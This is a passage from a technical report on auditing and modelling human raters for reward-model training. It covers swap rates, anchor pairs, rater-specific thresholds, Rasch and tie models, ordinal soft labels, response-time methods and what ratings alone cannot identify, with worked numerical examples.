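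Suppose 100 annotators are going to make 300 comparisons each. The design below adds 27 comparisons per person, or 9% more. It also adds some interviews and, if the annotators give ratings too, 18 reference responses. The last column gives approximate 95% ranges for everything except the interviews.

| Part of the audit | Size | What it estimates | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews before collection starts | 30 people from the same pool | Which misreadings exist | 79–96% chance of finding one that 10% of people share |
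| Repeated pairs, with sides switched | 10 per annotator, 1,000 in total | Swap rate | 13% to 17%, if agreement is 75% |
| Anchor pairs | 5 per annotator, 500 in total | Share of random answers | 6% to 14%, if 95% are correct |
| Pairs that separate two readings | The same 12 for everyone | Share of annotators who use the wrong reading | 4% to 15%, if 8 of the 100 fail |
| Reference responses | The same 18 for everyone | Difference in harshness between two groups of 50 | About 3.6 points either way on a 100-point scale |

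The last row assumes that annotators vary as much as the people in Benjamin and colleagues' survey. The ranges for repeats and anchors treat every answer as independent, but one careless annotator can produce several errors. To allow for this, the developer should recalculate the results many times on random samples of annotators, keeping each annotator's answers together, which will usually widen the ranges. Ten repeats are far too few to judge any one annotator.

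The interviews come first because the fourth part depends on them. Suppose the developer wants actionable advice, but some interviewees thought "helpful" meant supportive. Each of the 12 pairs would contain a plain response with a workable plan and a warm response without one. If annotators accidentally select the response they didn't intend in 15% of pairs, someone who reads the question correctly should pick the plan about ten times, and someone who thinks it asks about support should pick it about twice. If the developer flags anyone who picks the plan six times or fewer, slips would cause fewer than 1 in 200 annotators who read the question correctly to be flagged. The interviewees shouldn't work on the dataset afterwards, because the discussion may have taught them the intended reading.

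Some annotators who fail may have understood the question but care more about support. To separate them from those who misread it, the developer can show the definition of "helpful" to everyone who failed and give them 12 new pairs. Annotators who still choose support may disagree with the definition or may have ignored it, so it is worth asking them which.

About half of the repeated pairs should be ones the annotator first marked "slightly better", because swap rates may be much higher for those pairs. The repeats should come at least 20 comparisons after the originals, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest.

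The developer shouldn't add the results together, because a random answer also shows up as a swap when the annotator sees the pair again, and correcting for both would count the same error twice. It is more useful to compare them to estimate how many swaps come from carelessness. If annotators choose wrongly on 5% of the anchor pairs but have a swap rate of 15% on real ones, carelessness probably explains only about a third of the swaps. The rest may come from close calls or unsettled preferences, which stricter attention checks won't fix. It's also best to separate annotators with different readings before correcting for swaps, since otherwise the correction will strengthen whatever majority the misreading has produced.

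If the dataset is complete, the developer can ask some of the original annotators to judge a sample of old pairs again, although their views may have changed. Clayton and colleagues also describe a way to estimate consistency without repeats. They measured how often people's choices agreed on pairs of questions that differed in seven features, six, five and so on, and extended the trend to zero differences. The results were close to the direct estimates in all eight studies. The method would be difficult to use with free text, which has no fixed list of features to count.

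As a last resort, they suggest borrowing swap rates from similar studies and trying a range of values. With the swap rates of 11% to 16% from their own studies, an observed preference of 60% would become 63% to 65%.

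## Modelling how each rater uses the scale

A developer who has measured how raters use a format can account for it in the loss function. The simplest way is to give each rater separate thresholds, so that a 4 from a harsh rater counts as a higher rating than a 4 from a generous one. Other models include ties, degrees of preference and the time a rater takes to decide. These models can correct for how people express a judgment, but developers need other evidence to establish what people were judging.

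### A lenient rater and a severe one

The threshold model described earlier uses the same thresholds for everyone. A cumulative-link model can let them vary by rater. If $f_i$ is the reward model's score for response $i$, and $\tau_{jk}$ is rater $j$'s threshold between categories $k$ and $k+1$, then

$$P(Y_{ij} = k) = \sigma(\tau_{jk} - f_i) - \sigma(\tau_{j,k-1} - f_i), \qquad L = -\sum_{i,j} \log P(Y_{ij} = y_{ij})$$

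where $y_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $j$ actually gave. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the network's weights.

Suppose two raters each rate the same 100 responses, all about equally good, and let that quality be 0. Each rater's thresholds are then easy to fit by hand. The threshold above each category is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of that rater's ratings in that category or below.

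| Rating | Lenient rater | Threshold above | Severe rater | Threshold above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −3.89 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 2 | 5% | −2.59 | 30% | 0.00 |
| 3 | 13% | −1.39 | 30% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.00 | 15% | 2.94 |
| 5 | 50% | none | 5% | none |

Now each rater judges some new responses. For a rating of 2, 3 or 4, the likelihood is highest when the response's score is halfway between the thresholds on either side of that rating. Standardising, the usual quick fix, subtracts the rater's average (4.21 for the lenient rater, 2.55 for the severe one) from each rating and divides the result by the rater's standard deviation (0.98 and 1.12).

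| New response | Raw rating | Standardised | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, rated by the lenient rater | 4 | −0.21 | −0.69 |
| Q, rated by the severe rater | 2 | −0.49 | −0.69 |
| R, rated by the severe rater | 3 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

A reward model trained on raw averages would learn that P is the best of the three. Standardising the ratings moves R to the top, as the threshold model does, but still puts P ahead of Q. That is wrong because the lenient rater's 4 and the severe rater's 2 cover the same range of quality, from −1.39 to 0. The error arises because standardising treats the steps between ratings as equal, and half of the lenient rater's ratings are 5s.

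A 5 from the lenient rater shows only that the response's score is probably above 0. The likelihood keeps rising as the score goes up, so the model needs a second rating, or a penalty on extreme scores, to produce a finite estimate. Thresholds between rarely used categories are also imprecise. The lenient rater gave only two 1s, so the 95% range for the lowest threshold runs from about −5.3 to −2.5. A hierarchical model pulls estimates like this towards the average for all raters, which is sensible because Benjamin and colleagues found that their corrections for individuals were imprecise.

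### One number for severity

The severe rater's thresholds are between 2.5 and 2.9 higher than the lenient rater's all the way up the scale, so a single number would describe the difference between them almost as well. The many-facet Rasch model, from educational testing, works this way. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

$$\log \frac{P(Y = k)}{P(Y = k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

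where $\theta$ is the level of the thing being rated, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the question, $\alpha$ is the rater's severity, and the thresholds $\tau_k$ are common to all raters. The difficulty term matters when raters score several qualities. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits the model to ratings of summaries, uses it to allow for qualities on which high scores are harder to get.

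A single severity number can't describe a rater who avoids both ends of the scale, so *VetScore* (2026) estimates separate thresholds for each annotator who scored the potential harm of claims in veterinary advice. The thresholds differed substantially, and the paper concludes that much of the apparent disagreement arose because annotators used the scale in systematically different ways, not because they scored inconsistently. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) also treats rater effects as error that developers should remove from human labels.

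Modelling individual raters predates RLHF for chatbots. Lakshminarayanan (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, modelled both the difficulty of each item and the expertise of each annotator. On two sets of search-relevance ratings from Mechanical Turk, the model performed as well as or better than existing models, and annotators who answered at random distorted its results less than they distorted the mean, median or majority vote.

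Rasch models can also reveal a badly built scale. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer ten questions about social media comments that people had already rated for hatefulness. On some questions the estimated thresholds were in the wrong order, which means that at least one category is never the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. A cumulative-link model forces its thresholds into order, so the same fault would appear there as a very narrow category. Agreement between the language models did not reveal the fault. It was 0.758 on the question about violence, where 1 is perfect, even though that question's thresholds were badly out of order. The usual repair is to merge categories. The people who built the dataset had already reduced the question about genocide from five options to two because human raters' thresholds were out of order.

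### What a tie tells the reward model

Rao and Kupper's 1967 model treats a tie as a difference too small for the rater to notice. It adds one parameter, $\lambda \ge 1$, to Bradley–Terry:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \lambda e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B - \ln \lambda)$$

The probability of a tie is whatever remains after both kinds of win. This is the threshold model with "equal" as a middle category, which gave a gap of 0.32 in the earlier example of 25 votes for A, 15 for B and 60 ties. Davidson's 1970 model gives the tie a weight of its own:

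$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A} e^{r_B}}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + \nu\sqrt{e^{r_A} e^{r_B}}}$$

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains how the two models differ. Davidson started from the principle that the odds of A beating B should depend only on the two scores, which Rao and Kupper's model violates. For the 25–15–60 pair on its own, Davidson's model therefore gives a gap of ln(25/15), or 0.51, the same as if the developer had deleted the ties. Ties affect the gap once many pairs share the same $\nu$. If equally good responses normally tie only 40% of the time, a pair with 60% ties must be close, and the gap falls to 0.33.

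In both models, a tie is evidence that two scores should be close together, but a tie between responses with very different scores has a larger effect in Rao and Kupper's model than in Davidson's. Suppose equally good responses have a 40% chance of a tie in each model. When the reward gap is 4, that chance falls to 3% in Rao and Kupper's model and 15% in Davidson's. A tie on that pair then adds 3.4 to the loss in the first model and 1.9 in the second, and it pulls the scores together more strongly in the first. If some raters press "equal" just to finish quickly, those ties will distort the scores less in Davidson's model.

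Many developers avoid adding a parameter for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that earlier work on chatbot rankings counted a tie as halfway between a win and a loss. There is little evidence that modelling ties improves reward models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits, but had no human-annotated preference data with ties to test them on.

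### Labels for degrees of preference

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue that a reward model has no need to predict ties, only the general direction of people's preferences. They turn each answer into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1 and use it as a soft label:

$$L = -Z \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1 - Z) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

With three options, "A is better" becomes 1, "same" becomes 0.5 and "B is better" becomes 0. The method assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. If this holds, finer labels have the same average as win-or-lose labels but vary less, so the reward model has less noise to overfit. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, a win-or-lose label has a variance of 0.16, while a three-level label that is 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the rest has a variance of 0.06.

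Liu and colleagues tested this on two small models, with RewardBench as the test on unfamiliar data:

| Training labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding the middle option. But a larger reward model generated all of these labels using a procedure that makes the assumption true, and human raters may not satisfy it. Suppose 75% of people prefer A, but everyone is cautious and marks their preferred response only "slightly better", which the developer codes as 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The average label is then 0.625, and the learned reward gap is 0.51 instead of 1.10.

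Liu and colleagues suggest preventing this by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This gives the label a definite value, but an annotator who follows the instruction is predicting what other people think and may no longer be reporting a preference. Coyne would class that prediction as evidence about a community.

They also varied the share of ties in a training set of fixed size. A moderate share helped on data like the training set, but the results on RewardBench were mixed. With 25% ties, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 76.7% for Llama and from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma, while with 50% it fell slightly below the starting point for both. Training only on ties failed completely, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

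Part of their case against Rao and Kupper's model was that extending it to five levels would mean tuning several parameters by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, get around this by learning the thresholds during training. Their model puts thresholds on the reward gap between two responses. With invented thresholds of 0.3, 1.2 and 2.5, and the same values with a minus sign for the other side, a gap of 0.8 in A's favour gives these predictions:

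| Label | Predicted share |
|---|---|
| A much better | 15% |
| A better | 25% |
| A slightly better | 22% |
| About equal | 13% |
| B better to any degree | 25% |

The margin and scaled losses described earlier need someone to choose how much each label is worth, for example that "much better" is worth three times "slightly better". This model instead fits the thresholds between labels to the ratings. If raters hardly ever use "much better", its threshold moves up and the label comes to stand for a larger gap. However, all raters share one set of thresholds, so the model treats a cautious rater's "slightly better" the same as a bold rater's.

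### Strength of preference from response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. The drift-diffusion model from psychology explains this by supposing that evidence builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary on one side or the other. The average speed of the build-up, called the drift, is the difference in value between the two options. If $v$ is the drift and the boundaries are at 1 and −1, then

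$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(2v), \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{\tanh(v)}{v}$$

The first formula is Bradley–Terry again, with the gap doubled. The second contains information that choices lack:

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

A developer would need a few hundred choices to distinguish the last two rows, but the average response times differ by a factor of two. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) built a loss function that uses these times and tolerates errors in estimating them. It relies on the difference in value being equal to the average choice (coded 1 or −1) divided by the average time. The loss function performed better than the ordinary one on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, but they simulated both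 the choices and the times from an existing reward model, so the test couldn't show whether people behave this way.

They also assumed that all raters share the same preferences. In the earlier example about student aid, 80% of users lose 1 point each from the information and the rest gain 10. If these users followed the drift-diffusion model, about 30% of choices would favour including the information. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives −0.65. The true average is +1.2, so the estimate still has the wrong sign.

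*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) solves this by weighting each choice according to its response time. The weights make the expected value of a rater's weighted choice equal to that rater's difference in value, so averaging over all raters gives 1.2, even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. This avoids the limit that Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for comparisons alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly shows that a reward model cannot always be adapted to new raters from their choices alone, but can be with their response times as well.

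Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and $10 later. It recovered the relative importance of money and delay slightly better than using choices alone, with a similarity to the target of about 0.998 versus 0.993 to 0.994. The proof assumes that all raters are equally cautious, i.e. that they have the same boundary. If they aren't, people who decide quickly by habit would seem to care more, and the method would give their opinions too much weight.

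Response times are also harder to interpret for text, because a rater has to read two responses before comparing them. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested response times on MultiPref, the dataset in which four people compared each pair. To account for slow readers and long texts, they ranked times only within groups, such as one annotator's comparisons. They then trained the reward model to give larger gaps to faster choices. With simulated times, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training using 61% to 83% of the data. With real times, it did poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotators' other tasks, which included justifying each choice, obscured the signal. Response times might work better on a form with a single question, but nobody has yet shown this for chatbot responses.

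### What ratings alone cannot identify

Suppose one rater's average is 4.2 and another's is 2.6, and they have rated entirely different responses. The first may be more lenient or may have seen better responses. In the cumulative-link model, adding 1 to all of one rater's thresholds and 1 to the score of every response that rater saw leaves every predicted rating unchanged, so collecting more data of this kind cannot separate a rater's severity from the quality of the responses.

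Standardising each rater's scores assumes that everyone saw equally good responses. If one rater gives a strong chatbot's answers 4s and 5s, and an equally strict rater gives a weak chatbot's answers 1s and 2s, standardising makes the two chatbots look identical.

The remedy is to have raters share some items, or at least to assign items at random. The dataset that Sachdeva and Boudol used has a core of 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each, which puts its raters on a common scale. Two raters don't need to share items directly if a chain of other raters links them. With 20 shared responses, we could estimate the difference between the averages of the lenient and severe raters above to within about 0.65 points. Severity can also drift over time, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out, so it is better to spread the shared items through the job than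 to put them all at the start.

A reward model can partly separate a rater's severity from the quality of the responses, because one network scores all the responses and similar texts go to different raters. This works least well when raters specialise. If one person rates nearly all the medical answers and gives them low ratings, the model can fit those ratings equally well by treating the rater as severe or the answers as bad.

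Comparisons cancel out a rater's severity but have a similar weakness. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) deals with datasets in which the comparisons don't link all the items, so the usual estimates don't exist. Scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one from the other. A preference dataset with one pair per prompt is far from meeting this condition. Anything that makes a reward model's scores comparable between prompts therefore comes from the network rather than the raters.

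Models that estimate each rater's reliability have a further ambiguity. If A is better and raters pick the better response 80% of the time, the data look the same as if B were better and raters were right only 20% of the time. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) resolves this by ruling out adversarial raters, who would be wrong more often than right. This is reasonable when errors are slips, but if most raters misread the question in the same way, the model will classify the few who understood it as unreliable.

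It is even harder to tell whether a rater is judging a different construct or has different values. A model can give each rater separate weights for warmth and accuracy, but it has the same limit as tests of measurement invariance. A rater who misreads "helpful" as supportive and one who values support more can give the same ratings to every response, so both explanations have the same likelihood. Only evidence other than the ratings, such as an interview, can separate them.

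### Whether a better noise model is enough

Ghafouri and colleagues fairly present the opposing view that researchers already have the right tools, including Bradley–Terry models with parameters for each annotator, hierarchical models with effects for each item, and loss functions that tolerate wrong labels.

A noise-robust loss shows what these tools do well. If raters click on the wrong side with probability $s$, the developer can put that directly into the formula:

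$$L_{\text{robust}} = -\log\big[(1-s)\,\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + s\,\sigma(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}})\big]$$

Suppose the reward model scores the rejected response 5 points higher than the chosen one. The ordinary loss is 5.0 and pushes the scores towards each other with nearly full force. With $s$ at 10%, the robust loss is 2.2 and the push is about a twentieth as strong, because the formula treats the label as a probable slip. This keeps a few mistaken clicks from distorting the model, but it also gives little influence to a minority who sincerely and consistently disagree, because the formula treats their choices as probable slips too.

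Ghafouri and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that such tools aren't enough. The weaker one is that inconsistent raters in PluriHarms were also more permissive, whereas standard noise models treat errors as symmetrical. But a severity parameter is designed to capture raters who tend to be harsh or permissive, and a model can estimate each rater's severity and noise together.

Their other reason is that the different kinds of response call for different treatment. Suppose 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose B. Bradley–Terry fits a gap of 0.41, but several explanations fit the same split:

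| What produced the split | Gap the developer should want |
|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 0.41 |
| Raters click on the wrong side 20% of the time | 0.69 |
| Half of the raters have no opinion and choose at random | 0.85 |
| A third misread the question and all choose B | 2.20 |
| 60% care more about accuracy and 40% about warmth | No single answer |

The noise modellers are right about the second and third rows. Developers can estimate the missing rates from repeated pairs and anchor questions, and a suitable model can then remove the slips and random answers. For the last two rows, a model can identify the group of raters who choose B, but it can't determine whether to discard their answers, rewrite the question or give them some influence. Someone has to find out why those raters chose B before deciding. The two sides disagree more about whether a developer can skip that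 step than about statistics.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found some evidence against relying on a single noise level for each rater. Raters in their data didn't fall into separate good and bad groups, and demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. In PluriHarms, the variance in inconsistency was 0.036 between harm themes and 0.008 between annotators, so a noise parameter for each rater would miss most of the variation. But part of the variance between themes must come from their different mixes of mild and serious requests.

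Sachdeva and Boudol's approach is closer to Ghafouri and colleagues' than its equations might suggest. When ratings don't fit the model, researchers in the Rasch tradition treat the poor fit as information about the questions or the raters, rather than adding parameters to remove it. A developer who adds parameters may improve the fit but lose the warning that a question was unclear.

### Whether correction improves the trained model

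A model of rater behaviour can fit the labels better without making the reward model more useful. Afsharrad and colleagues ran the broadest test, using three base models, two datasets of human preferences and two benchmarks. Their best version, with the same thresholds for both sides, beat the margin, scaled and soft-label losses in 7 of the 12 combinations. Its average score over the six combinations on each benchmark was between 1 and 5 percentage points higher than that of each of the other losses. These results are encouraging but uneven. In one combination it scored 76.8%, compared with 80.7% for soft labels.

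It was much better at predicting how strongly people preferred a response. On 448 held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2, it predicted the correct level out of seven 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The other reward models, with thresholds fitted after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%, so thresholds seem to help most when they are trained together with the network.

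Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when the model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the scores was 87% smaller than for plain Bradley–Terry. This figure means less than it seems to, because reward scores have no fixed unit, and dividing all of a model's scores by eight would shrink the gap by about as much. The method also includes a penalty that keeps the thresholds small, which tends to shrink the scores as well. The number of wrong rankings doesn't depend on the unit, and it fell by 35%, from 433 to 282.

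Another test used deliberately corrupted labels. When labels were moved by one level, the RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even if every label was moved, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random did no harm. These results support the view that learned thresholds can compensate for errors in how people use the scale. They don't cover raters who misread the question, who would consistently choose the wrong response with normal confidence.

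Kaufmann and colleagues got a clearer gain from agreement between raters than from anything an individual rater did. When they trained the reward model to give larger gaps to pairs on which more of the four annotators agreed, its score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, rose by 3.0 points. Using annotators' own labels of a preference as slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. The baseline used no information about strength, so ordinary training on all four votes might have produced part of the 3.0-point gain. Agreement can also be low when individual preferences are strong. In about one in nine MultiPref pairs, annotators had significant preferences on both sides, and this method would treat those pairs as weak preferences.

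Better benchmark scores don't guarantee a better chatbot. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained the final system on the learned reward in four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. Performance generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error, and the information about preference strength came from the true reward, which no developer would have. A direct test would train two chatbots on the same human ratings, one of them with thresholds for each rater, and have new people who had read the definition of "helpful" compare the results.
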